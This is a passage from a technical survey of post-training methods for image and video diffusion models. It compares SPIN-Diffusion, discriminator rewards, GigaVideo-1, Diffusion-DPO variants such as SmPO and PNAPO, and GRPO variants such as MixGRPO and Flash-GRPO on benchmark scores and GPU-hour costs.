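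Let d(x) be the change in the network's prediction error on image x since the last round, so that a negative value means improvement. In simplified form, the loss is

L = E log(1 + exp(β[d(x_data) − d(x_copy)]))

The loss falls when the network improves more on the dataset's image than on the copy's. The method assumes that every image in the dataset is better than what the generator can make, so a modern generator trained on mediocre photographs could get worse. If the two sets of images become indistinguishable, the generator has nothing left to learn, so the dataset limits the quality it can reach.

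The SPIN-Diffusion experiments trained on winning images from Pick-a-Pic rather than photographs, so they discarded the losing images but still relied on human choices to identify the winners. After three rounds, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an average PickScore of 22.00, compared with 21.45 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same winners and 21.89 for the team's own Diffusion-DPO run, which also used the losers. SPIN-Diffusion beat that run on PickScore for 62.4% of prompts and on aesthetic score for 86.8%. The aesthetic result is weaker evidence of human preference, since the aesthetic scorer matched people's choices only 52% of the time.

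### Rewards from a discriminator

Adversarial training uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell reference images from generated ones. The generator gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its output as a reference image. *AdaGen* (2026) uses such a reward partly because the reward needs no human preference data. A discriminator can provide a reward for a single sample, which is hard to do with standard statistics such as the Fréchet Inception Distance because they compare large sets of images.

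Mao and colleagues built their discriminator on DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without human labels. They kept that network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features for the whole image and for randomly chosen patches. The whole image counts for 70% of the reward and the patches for 30%. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3 on this reward with GRPO, using eight H100s, while continuing to train the discriminator on Stable Diffusion 3's new images.

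Despite the paper's title, the reference images came from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, which made eight for each prompt. The discriminator can reward any feature that separates the two models' images, whether or not people care about it. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used this to give the generator an anime style by training with anime references. A developer who wants better hands without a new style would have to choose references that match the existing style.

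Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts in each setting. They found the trained model's images more attractive than the original's in 72.4% of comparisons, and preferred them for quality in 93.5% of comparisons with a model trained on PickScore. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference images lost more than 70% of comparisons on both attractiveness and quality, so the adversarial reward did more than make the model copy the references. A set of 200 reference images worked about as well as 1,000 on a measure of similarity to the references. But text accuracy rose only from 59% to 69%, compared with 91% for the OCR rule.

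The same approach can correct an existing reward model. The team also used PickScore as the reward, retraining its last two layers whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the references. The final PickScore was almost the same with this correction as without it (22.78 and 22.82), but the evaluators preferred the image quality with the correction 70% of the time.

### GigaVideo-1 and its four GPU-hours

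*GigaVideo-1* (Bao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open video model, for 4 GPU-hours without new human labels raised its VBench-2.0 scores by about 4 points on average.

A language model writes prompts that target a known weakness, such as showing two actions in the wrong order. Existing generators make about 9,500 clips from these prompts and another 3,500 from captions of real videos. The language model also writes yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and LLaVA-Video-7B scores how well the clip matches the expected answers. The method discards clips with a score of zero or no reliable score, then trains on the rest with the ordinary velocity loss, giving more weight to clips with higher scores. A penalty keeps the output close to the real videos.

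In a test on interactions between people, training with the weights raised the benchmark score from 72.33 to 80.67, compared with 75.00 when the same clips all counted equally. Discarding clips reduced the training time from 23 GPU-hours to 3.6, which is the source of the figure in the paper's title.

That figure covers training on one of 17 dimensions. Training on all 17 separately takes about 68 GPU-hours and produces 17 models, and the 4-point gain comes from averaging each model's result on its own dimension. When Bao and colleagues trained a single general model on all the dimensions, the average rose by about 2 points, from 52.12 to 54.27. However, the score for consistency between viewpoints fell from 44.60 to 33.55, and the score for the accuracy of effects such as melting and freezing fell from 72.66 to 65.94.

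The 4 GPU-hours also exclude the compute needed to generate about 13,000 clips. At one GPU-minute each, the clips would take 217 GPU-hours, three times as much as training all 17 models. *VBench-2.0* reports that HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5 take over five minutes per clip on eight A100s at higher resolutions. At that rate, the clips would take about 8,700 GPU-hours. Some of the training clips came from larger or commercial generators, including HunyuanVideo, Sora and Kling, so the small model may have improved partly by imitating them.

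Some of GigaVideo-1's benchmark gains could also come from learning what the benchmark's scoring models rate highly. VBench-2.0 scores many of its dimensions with LLaVA-Video-7B, counts objects with the detector YOLO-World and tracks camera movement with CoTracker2. GigaVideo-1 used the same three models to score its training clips.

In a separate user study, people preferred the fine-tuned models to the original in an average of 88.8% of comparisons. Ten people judged five prompts per dimension, which makes 50 votes, but 50 votes cannot produce some of the reported results, such as 82.5%. People also preferred the fine-tuned model's camera movement 92.5% of the time, although its benchmark score for this did not improve. The study supports the claim that the videos got better, but not a precise estimate of how much.

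### How much human judgement remains

Most of these methods avoid new labels by reusing old ones. At least three of RankDPO's five scorers were trained on human choices. VideoPrefer's reward model started from HPSv2, SPIN-Diffusion used training images that people had picked, and Chen and colleagues used PickScore to select their photographs. Any bias in the earlier labels can carry over to the new generator without anyone having approved the result.

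A larger dataset doesn't remove a judge's bias, just as it doesn't remove the position bias in users' clicks. If a judge favours strong colours, a generator trained on more of its labels only learns that preference more reliably. Mao and colleagues report this bias in scorers built on CLIP (a network that matches images with text), including PickScore and HPS.

As with human annotators, using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the RankDPO experiments, prompt following improved by only 0.8 points when five judges replaced one, and visual quality fell slightly. Judges with similar training data and architecture probably share many errors.

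The argument for these methods is that reusing labels reduces the need for new ones, and that the results can go beyond the original labels. GPT-4V's choices raised HPSv2's accuracy on video from 59.3% to 66.4%, so they added information that the image labels lacked. When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment without filtering by PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept 59% of its PickScore gain and 69% of its HPSv3 gain, but only 27% of its ImageReward gain. Rules for text and counting don't depend on preference labels.

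This defence is weakest for faults that no earlier label covers. If a new video generator makes objects pass through each other in ways older models never did, a reused scorer has no human labels showing how much viewers mind. The labelling budget should go to these new faults, while software handles the familiar ones.

People also still have to check the finished model, but this takes far fewer judgements than building a dataset. Mao and colleagues collected 12,000 judgements for their whole evaluation. At 10 seconds each, that is about 33 hours, or $1,000 at $30 an hour, compared with $12,500 for the 50,000-pair image dataset in the earlier example.

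## Training offline on stored preference pairs

Once a team has pairs of images labelled with which one people or a scorer preferred, it can train on them without generating new images. The standard method is Diffusion-DPO, the baseline in several earlier comparisons. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a language-model technique that does not need a separate reward model.

### From a preference to a training loss

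DPO starts from the objective in the first section, which rewards good samples and penalises distance from the frozen starting model. That objective has an exact solution:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

The ideal model p* makes an image more likely than before if its reward is high and less likely if it is low. Z(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

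r(c, x) = β log[p*(x|c)/p_ref(x|c)] + β log Z(c)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both images in a pair share a prompt, so Z cancels. Putting the generator p_θ in place of p* gives the DPO loss:

L = −E log σ(β log[p_θ(x_w|c)/p_ref(x_w|c)] − β log[p_θ(x_l|c)/p_ref(x_l|c)])

The generator therefore serves as its own reward model. But the formula needs the probability of a finished image, which is intractable for a diffusion or flow model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, set out how Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem:

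1. It replaces the probability of the image with that of the whole path from noise to image, which is a product of one term per denoising step.
2. A dataset doesn't record the path behind each image, so the method mixes the image with random noise, as in the original training, and treats the result as a point on the path.
3. It uses one random noise level per update instead of adding up all the steps.
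4. Each step follows a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so its log-probability reduces to a squared error.

For a flow model, the result is

d(x) = ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x)‖² − ‖v_ref(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x)‖²

L = −E log σ(−β[d(x_w) − d(x_l)])

Here d(x) is the change in the network's error on image x since training began. β now includes the number of steps and other constants, so it is typically in the thousands. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 2,000, the loss drops to 0.13 if the error falls by 0.0005 on the preferred image and rises by the same amount on the rejected one.

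The loss would be equally low if the model became worse at predicting both images, with the error rising by 0.0005 on the preferred image and by 0.0015 on the rejected one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that, for language models, DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower loss raises the expected reward. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of progress, and a team should inspect new samples during training.

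### Eight passes per pair

Each image in a pair needs a forward and backward pass through the model being trained, which together take as much compute as three forward passes. It also needs one forward pass through the frozen model. A pair therefore takes the compute of 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 forward passes. Training needs no denoising loop, guidance or scoring because the images and their labels already exist.

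In the FLUX example from the section on compute, an online method with 25 denoising steps and 4 trained steps needs 37 passes per sample, or 74 for two samples. The 4.3 million passes in that run would be enough for about 530,000 updates on stored pairs.

Removing the frozen model saves less compute than the number of passes would predict. MaPO, a variant without a frozen model, needs 6 passes per pair, which should save 25%. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 834 GPU-hours for MaPO on SDXL and 976 for Diffusion-DPO, a saving of 15%.

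The number of updates matters more, and it varies widely between papers. The same comparison lists 204.8 hours on A800 processors for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yang and colleagues needed 56.2 hours on the slower A6000 to train the same model on all of Pick-a-Pic. A claim that Diffusion-DPO takes several times as much compute as another method therefore depends on how long the baseline ran.

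### SmPO-Diffusion

SmPO-Diffusion (Lu et al., 2025) changes both the labels and the noise. The table gives median scores on 3,200 HPDv2 prompts. All training used Pick-a-Pic v2.

| Model | Training | A800 GPU-hours | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | – | 20.83 | 23.61 | −0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Not stated | 21.64 | 28.60 | 0.74 |
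| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 204.8 | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SmPO | 41.3 | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.89 |
| SDXL | None | – | 22.75 | 28.45 | 0.88 |
| SDXL | Ordinary fine-tuning | Not stated | 22.17 | 28.39 | 0.76 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 976.0 | 23.13 | 30.06 | 1.18 |
| SDXL | SmPO | 150.8 | 23.62 | 32.53 | 1.33 |

SmPO used about a fifth as many GPU-hours as Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and less than a sixth as many on SDXL. The paper's advertised 26-fold speed-up is relative to Diffusion-KTO, which took 1,056 GPU-hours.

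The change to the labels concerns close pairs. Diffusion-DPO treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. SmPO scores both images with PickScore, takes the higher-scoring one as the winner and multiplies β by

γ(2p − 1)

where p is the estimated probability that people prefer the winner and γ is 10. Lu and colleagues rescale the scores so that the largest possible gap in the dataset is 1. A gap of 0.1 then multiplies β by 0.5, and a gap of 1 multiplies it by 4.6. If the scores are equal, the multiplier is zero and the pair has no effect on the model. This procedure replaces the human choices in the dataset with PickScore's.

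SmPO's second change is to estimate the noise instead of drawing it at random. It runs the sampler backwards from the stored image for at most nine steps, a technique called DDIM inversion. One further step, called ReNoise, corrects the estimate using the network's prediction at the noisier point. The model therefore trains on states closer to those it would pass through when generating that image.

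Inversion increases the compute per pair from 8 passes to about 19, if it takes half the maximum number of steps on average. SmPO saves compute only because it trains on fewer pairs, about a thirteenth as many for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by this estimate. A developer could save more by limiting inversion to two steps, which reduced the total from 41.3 to 27.8 GPU-hours and lowered PickScore only from 22.08 to 22.06.

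PickScore both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the table's PickScore column is weaker evidence of improvement. But other tests suggest that the improvement is real. Adding inversion to Diffusion-DPO without the new labels raised HPSv2.1 from 25.11 to 28.71, most of the total gain. When HPSv2.1 replaced PickScore as the labeller, the PickScore was still 21.87, well above Diffusion-DPO's 21.29.

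In a small human study, six people compared SDXL images for 50 prompts and chose SmPO's as the best overall 72% of the time, against 22% for Diffusion-DPO and 3% each for MaPO and the original model. None of these tests measured Diffusion-DPO's quality after 41 hours, so the evidence that SmPO produces a better final model is stronger than the evidence for a fivefold saving at equal quality.

### When the pairs come from another model

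DPO can learn from any model's samples, so developers can reuse public datasets, but old samples may show faults that the current model no longer has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this mismatch grows in language models as training continues. *V-GRPO* (2026) says that a fixed dataset also limits which cases an image model can learn from.

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs in which one image shows a hand with six fingers and the other shows a hand with five. If a model already draws five fingers but bends them the wrong way, these pairs provide no information about that fault. Training on them may even use up some of the permitted distance from the starting model on a problem that no longer exists.

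The age of the data can matter a lot in ordinary fine-tuning. In the table, ordinary fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all three scores and made SDXL, the stronger model, worse on all three. According to Lu and colleagues, the dataset's images lie between the two models in quality. Diffusion-DPO improved both models because it learns from the difference between two images rather than simply copying the better one, so pairs stay useful for longer than single examples.

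A team can cheaply check whether a stored dataset is still useful by generating images with the model for 100 of the dataset's prompts and showing them to people beside the stored pairs. If people usually prefer the new image to both stored ones, training on the dataset probably won't improve the model much.

### Keeping the starting noise

PNAPO (Lu et al., 2026) has the model generate its own pairs and records the noise each image started from. It is designed for rectified flow models, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, whose paths from noise to image are nearly straight. Because both ends of the path are known, the mixing formula from the first section gives a good estimate of any point between them. The loss has the same form as in Diffusion-DPO, with the recorded noise in place of the random ε. Each pair still takes 8 passes, and the method needs no inversion.

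For each model, the team took 20,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, generated two images per prompt with 50 steps, and labelled the pairs with HPSv2.1. PNAPO also sets a higher β for pairs with a larger score gap, and halves β between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 so that the model can move further from its starting point.

| Model | Training | H800 GPU-hours for training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
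| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | None | – | 30.75 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Diffusion-DPO | 249.6 | 31.13 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | PNAPO | 20.8 | 31.62 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | – | 30.50 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Diffusion-DPO | 422.4 | 30.84 | 0.66 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PNAPO | 35.2 | 31.71 | 0.69 |

The reported 12-fold reduction for both models counts only training hours, not the time needed to generate the pairs. Generating 40,000 images at 50 steps each takes 2 million passes. At the 0.37 seconds per pass that Li and colleagues measured for FLUX, that is about 207 GPU-hours, nearly six times as long as the training, and would bring the total to about 242 hours. Adding the same 207 hours to the Diffusion-DPO run brings it to 629, so the reduction would be about 2.6-fold. These totals are approximate because the timings come from different hardware.

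The GenEval results are the most useful in the table because GenEval does not use HPSv2.1, which chose the winners. About half of the improvement on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came from counting, where the score rose from 0.56 to 0.71. In a study of FLUX images, ten people judged 20 pairs each and preferred PNAPO's images 56% of the time overall and 72% of the time for visual appeal.

The recorded noise accounts for only part of the improvement. On FLUX, it raised HPSv2.1 from 30.84 to 31.08, and adjusting β as well raised it to 31.71. Adjusting β alone gave 30.96, so the two changes together improve the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

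PNAPO can't use existing datasets, because they don't record the noise. A team that generates images for labelling should therefore save the random seeds and sampler settings, which take almost no space and normally allow it to recreate the noise later. PNAPO also can't use pairs from a different model, so Lu and colleagues could not train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on FLUX's images. The pairs also become outdated during training, since they show what the model generated beforehand.

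### Fresh pairs in every round

Iterated or online DPO keeps preference pairs from becoming outdated by generating new ones as the model changes. In each round, the current model generates several samples per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring samples form a pair for the DPO loss.

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) generated eight images per prompt, with 10 denoising steps each. Five scorers ranked the images, and those with the best and worst average ranks formed the pair. Without guidance, generation takes 80 passes and the update takes 8, so each pair requires 11 times as many passes as a stored one. With guidance, it would require 21 times as many.

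The eight samples give a clearer preference. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of eight are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two random samples. But PNAPO can reuse a pair after generating it with 100 passes. If each pair is used five times, PNAPO averages 28 passes per update, compared with 88 for a fresh pair used once.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images from online DPO scored higher than the original model's 75% of the time, averaged over the five scorers. Fine-tuning on only the best images gave a win rate of 51%, and 43% on SDXL. Hu and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning taught the model to copy the poor quality of images sampled in 10 steps. Both images in a DPO pair have this fault, so the DPO loss puts less weight on it. Short sampling runs are therefore safer for making pairs than for making examples to imitate.

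Training in repeated rounds also requires choosing which frozen model to compare with. The original model keeps training stable but becomes less relevant, while the model from the previous round allows faster change and more drift. Hu and colleagues' own method, Diff.-NPO, uses both. Weighting them equally worked best overall, raising the average win rate from 75% to 78%. The second frozen model adds only 2 passes to the 88, but it takes up memory. The same five scorers chose the training pairs and judged the results, with no human votes, so it remains uncertain how much the pictures improved.

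### Offline and online training on the same model

Li and colleagues compared stored and fresh pairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-DPO, the version of Diffusion-DPO for flow models. They also tested MixGRPO, their online method based on GRPO. The training reward included all three scores in the table.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.227 | 1.163 |
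| Flow-DPO, stored pairs | 0.304 | 0.222 | 1.452 |
| Flow-DPO, fresh pairs | 0.313 | 0.221 | 1.500 |
| MixGRPO | 0.342 | 0.236 | 1.485 |

DPO did slightly better with fresh pairs than with stored ones on two of the three scores. Both versions scored below the original model on PickScore, whereas MixGRPO improved all three scores. In this test, changing the training method made more difference than refreshing the pairs. The comparison doesn't include GPU-hours or human votes, so it can't show whether the small gain from fresh pairs justified the compute.

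A second comparison is possible on FLUX.1-dev, because PNAPO's labels came from HPSv2.1 and Li and colleagues trained one MixGRPO model on HPSv2.1 alone. The table shows their scores on the same scale.

| Scorer | PNAPO, offline: before, after | MixGRPO, online: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (used in training) | 30.5, 31.7 | 31.3, 37.3 |
| PickScore | 22.95, 23.19 | 22.7, 22.8 |
| ImageReward | 1.18, 1.22 | 1.09, 1.40 |
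| CLIP (match with the prompt) | 34.1, 34.7 | 38.8, 37.2 |

Online training raised the score it was optimising five times as much as PNAPO did. It also produced the larger gain on ImageReward, but its CLIP score fell while PNAPO's rose. The two papers used different numbers of test prompts, and PNAPO trained FLUX with LoRA, so only large gaps and opposite directions of change are meaningful. These fit how the methods work. An online run can keep producing images with higher scores, including some that score well only because of the scorer's mistakes, whereas an offline run can only learn from the images in its dataset.

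### When stored pairs are the better purchase

Offline training makes most sense when people can recognise a fault but no automated scorer can. Online training would need a reliable reward model first, while Diffusion-DPO can use the human choices directly. Labelling 20,000 pairs with three judges each would take 167 hours and cost $5,000 at the earlier rates of ten seconds per judgement and $30 an hour. The pairs should come from the model the team wants to improve.

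Offline training also suits a team that expects to train several times. Using the estimates above, one PNAPO run on FLUX takes 242 GPU-hours including generation, and three runs on the same pairs take about 312. One online run takes about 400, and three take 1,200. If suitable pairs already exist, each offline run takes only the 35 GPU-hours of training. The online model may still score higher, so these totals compare GPU-hours without assuming equal results.

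Online training is the better choice when a rule can check the answer and the model has a lot of room to improve. PNAPO brought Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's counting score to 0.71, while Flow-GRPO, trained on the counting rule, brought the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 95%. If the team already has recent pairs, a short offline run can still be a good first step, because it takes little compute and shows how much of the problem remains before the team spends more on rollouts.

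## Online training on fewer denoising steps

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate a group of samples for each prompt, then update the model on most or all of the denoising steps that produced them. Later methods update on only four steps, or one. This can cut training time by more than half, but the model may learn poorly unless the method also changes how it generates and compares samples.

### Making each step a random choice

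Reinforcement learning needs choices with known probabilities. A flow model's usual sampler makes no choices after drawing the starting noise, and the exact probability of the finished image is intractable. Liu and colleagues, in Flow-GRPO, and Xue and colleagues, in DanceGRPO, solve both problems by adding a little fresh noise at each step. In Flow-GRPO, a step from noise level t to t − h becomes

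x_{t−h} = x_t − h[v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)] + σ_t√h · ε

If σ_t is zero, this is the ordinary step along the predicted velocity. Otherwise, the last term adds fresh noise ε. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture, so the sampler removes more of the old noise than the ordinary step would, to offset the new noise. In theory, this keeps the overall distribution of images at each noise level the same. Liu and colleagues found that 40-step images from the random and deterministic samplers looked the same.

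Each step is now a draw from a bell curve. Its centre μ_θ is everything in the formula except the fresh noise, and its standard deviation is σ_t√h. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the step is

log p_θ(x_{t−h} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−h} − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²h)

which takes one network pass to compute without guidance.

The amount of noise needs tuning. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7. At a = 0.1, the samples in a group were too similar and the reward rose slowly. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and even more noise damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero. Xue and colleagues use a different noise scale, and levels above 0.3 on that scale sometimes caused the trained model to produce noisy images.

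### From a group of rewards to an update

GRPO scores all the samples for a prompt and converts each reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Four samples with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 get advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Both methods apply a sample's advantage to every trained step behind it, because the reward model scores only the finished image. The model then maximises the average, over samples and trained steps, of

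min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)A), where ρ = p_θ(step) / p_old(step)

The ratio ρ compares the step's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. When the advantage is positive, making the step more probable raises the objective until ρ reaches 1 + δ. Beyond that point, clipping sets the gradient to zero, which limits how far one batch can move the model. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that clipping does nothing if every sample comes from the current model, since ρ is then always 1. Clipping matters when a trainer makes several updates per batch or, as in *OP-GRPO* (2026), uses samples from an older version of the model.

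Liu and colleagues generate 24 images per prompt and train on every denoising step. Xue and colleagues train on a random 60% of the steps. They give all samples for a prompt the same starting noise because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video.

Both methods greatly raise the scores they train on. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, while the older method DDPO reached 0.297. On HunyuanVideo, DanceGRPO raised VideoAlign's motion score from 1.37 to 3.85.

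### Cutting steps without changing the method

The simplest way to save compute is to generate the training samples in fewer steps. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of steps from 40 to 10 and trained on all 10. If no guidance or KL penalty is used, the formula from the section on compute gives 40 passes per sample instead of 160. They found that training was more than four times faster on all three tasks, with no loss in the final reward.

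The 10-step samples have shifted colours and blurred details, but all samples in a group share these faults, as do both samples in each short-run pair in online DPO. After training, the model can use 40 steps again when generating for users. Reducing the number of steps to five did not consistently speed up training and sometimes slowed it down, although it should have halved the compute again.

Training on fewer of the generated steps is riskier. Xue and colleagues tested several selections of steps on the image version of HunyuanVideo. The first 30% of steps, when the picture is mostly noise, contributed most to the improvement. But training on those alone gave worse results than training on all steps, probably because the model wasn't trained to refine details. As a compromise, they train on a random 60% of steps by default.

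*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between early and late steps to entropy. Random noise at a high-entropy step can lead to very different pictures, while noise at a low-entropy step leads to samples that are hard to tell apart. If two samples look almost the same, the gap between their rewards is little help in judging which step was better. The method therefore merges consecutive low-entropy steps into one larger random step and compares only samples that share it.

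### A moving window of random steps

MixGRPO, the method of Li and colleagues, adds randomness only at the steps it trains on:

- Inside a window of four steps, the sampler adds fresh noise and the model trains on the result.
- Outside the window, the sampler is deterministic and the model does not train.

The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves one step later every 25 iterations. At that pace, a 300-iteration run with 25 denoising steps reaches only step 15, so the last ten steps get no direct training.

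The table shows results on FLUX.1-dev. UnifiedReward is another model that predicts human preference.

| Method | Passes to generate, steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | – | – | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO | 25, 14 | 291.3 | 0.356 | 0.233 | 1.436 | 3.397 |
| DanceGRPO, random steps | 25, 4 | 150.0 | 0.334 | 0.225 | 1.335 | 3.374 |
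| DanceGRPO, first steps | 25, 4 | 150.1 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 1.235 | 3.325 |
| MixGRPO | 25, 4 | 149.3 | 0.369 | 0.238 | 1.645 | 3.419 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, moving window | 16 on average, 4 | 112.4 | 0.358 | 0.236 | 1.528 | 3.407 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 8, 4 | 83.3 | 0.357 | 0.232 | 1.624 | 3.402 |

MixGRPO trains in nearly 50% less time than DanceGRPO's usual setting and achieves higher scores. Training DanceGRPO on four denoising steps saves just as much time but lowers its scores.

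Confining the randomness to the window probably explains much of this difference. When DanceGRPO trains on four of 25 steps, the noise at the other 21 still affects the reward. If every step contributed equally to the variation in reward, only 16% of it would come from the trained steps. In MixGRPO, the samples for a prompt share their starting noise and differ only because of the noise added inside the window.

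One of Li and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. With the window fixed at the first four steps, MixGRPO scored 0.354 on HPSv2.1 and 1.580 on ImageReward, while DanceGRPO scored 0.333 and 1.235 when trained on the same steps. Moving the window brought a smaller improvement, to 0.367 and 1.629. The main table's slightly higher MixGRPO scores come from a sampler that leaves fewer artefacts in the training images.

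MixGRPO-Flash saves more compute by running the deterministic steps after the window with DPM-Solver++, a sampler that completes the same part of the denoising in fewer passes. It doesn't use this sampler before the window because the random steps would amplify the errors it introduced, spoiling the images and their rewards.

The 71% saving in the paper's abstract is for the version with a fixed window. Because that window stays at the start, the fast sampler can cover the other 21 steps in four passes. The version with a moving window saves 61%. At these speeds, 300 iterations on 32 processors take about 220 GPU-hours with a fixed window and 300 with a moving one, compared with about 400 for ordinary MixGRPO.

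The scores are weaker evidence than the timings because Li and colleagues trained on several preference scorers at once. In the run from the previous section that used only HPSv2.1 as its reward, MixGRPO scored 1.40 on ImageReward against DanceGRPO's 1.14, but its UnifiedReward score was no higher than the original model's. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, MixGRPO scored 0.342 on HPSv2.1 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.331. Both methods generated images in 10 steps, but MixGRPO trained on 4 of them and Flow-GRPO on all 10, so the formula gives a saving of 45%.

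Reducing the window to one step lowered HPSv2.1 only from 0.367 to 0.359 and left ImageReward unchanged. But UnifiedReward fell from 3.418 to 3.235, below the original model's score. Going from four steps to one also saves much less compute than going from 14 to four, so four is a safer default for images.

### One trained step per prompt

Training on a single denoising step is more attractive for video, where updates also use a lot of memory. *Flash-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual compute for fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter video model at hundreds of GPU-days per experiment. Its method trains on one step per prompt and corrects two problems that make a simple version of single-step training fail.

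The simple version picks a random step separately for each sample in a group and adds fresh noise there, but the average reward depends on which step is picked. Suppose samples with noise at an early step score 4 on average, samples with noise at a late step score 5, and half the group uses each. The group average is then 4.5. GRPO gives a negative advantage to an early-noise sample that scores 4.4, although that is better than usual for its step, and a positive advantage to a late-noise sample that scores 4.6, although that is worse than usual. The model then learns partly from which step received the noise instead of from the quality of its choices.

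He et al. correct this by using the same step for every sample of a prompt, which they call iso-temporal grouping. Different prompts use different steps, so each batch still covers a range of noise levels.

That range causes the other problem. The size of the gradient depends on the noise level through the factor

λ(t) = √h/σ_t + σ_t√h(1 − t)/(2t)

With equal step sizes and Flow-GRPO's formula for σ_t, λ(t) is proportional to √((1 − t)/t). A step at t = 0.05, when the picture is almost finished, has 19 times as much weight as one at t = 0.95. The sampler adds the least noise at these late steps, so training gives the most weight to the random changes that affect the picture least. He et al. divide each advantage by λ(t), which gives every noise level the same weight.

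They tested both corrections on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, using HPSv3 as the reward:

| Training | HPSv3 score | Stable training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67 | – |
| One step, no corrections | 4.64 | No |
| Same step for each prompt | 5.31 | No |
| Same step and equal gradient weights | 5.42 | Yes |

Using the same step for each prompt accounts for most of the improvement in the score. Equal gradient weights add less, but without them the reward crashed after 300 to 400 GPU-hours, so a team that runs only a short pilot could miss the problem.

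MixGRPO's one-step window did not have the same problem on FLUX. All prompts in a MixGRPO iteration use the same window, so neither the rewards in a group nor the gradients in a batch mix different noise levels.

In the next comparison, each method is used to train the same Wan2.1 model for 350 GPU-hours. The paper does not specify the GPU type. Flow-GRPO-Fast is a faster version of Flow-GRPO, limited here to training on one denoising step. The scores come from VBench, an automatic video benchmark.

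| Method | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wan2.1 | 65.46 | 66.79 | 97.56 | 88.84 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast, one step | 65.92 | 65.96 | 98.46 | 88.15 |
| Flow-GRPO | 65.79 | 68.60 | 97.28 | 87.92 |
| Flash-GRPO | 66.43 | 68.28 | 98.70 | 90.00 |

Flash-GRPO scored highest on three of the four measures, and Flow-GRPO scored highest on the fourth, imaging quality. Most of the differences are small, and the paper reports no human votes. The one-step version of Flow-GRPO-Fast scored lower on imaging quality than the original model, which is more evidence against cutting steps without other changes.

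The Flow-GRPO baseline trained on only the first half of the denoising steps, although the paper describes it as full-trajectory. To save compute, He and colleagues also compared the reward curves over only the first half of the training schedule. In that period, Flash-GRPO reached about 5.4 on HPSv3 and Flow-GRPO about 5.1, and Flow-GRPO's reward collapsed between 200 and 400 GPU-hours. The result supports using Flash-GRPO when compute is limited, but it can't show which method would score higher after a full run, or whether better settings would have kept Flow-GRPO stable.

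He and colleagues also report that Flash-GRPO reduces training compute sixfold. Training on fewer steps explains only part of this reduction. With 20 denoising steps and guidance throughout, the baseline takes 40 passes to generate a sample and the equivalent of 60 to train on half its steps. Flash-GRPO also takes 40 passes to generate a sample but only the equivalent of 6 to train, so each iteration needs 2.2 times less compute. The rest of the reduction has to come from faster learning, which is hard to generalise to other runs because the baseline was unstable.

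The choice between shared and different starting noise also needs testing before a large run. Flash-GRPO gives each sample in a group different starting noise, and Xue and colleagues found that this causes reward hacking on video. A sample can also earn a high reward mainly because of its starting noise rather than the step being trained. The ablation by He and colleagues doesn't include a version with shared starting noise.

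### Skipping both ends

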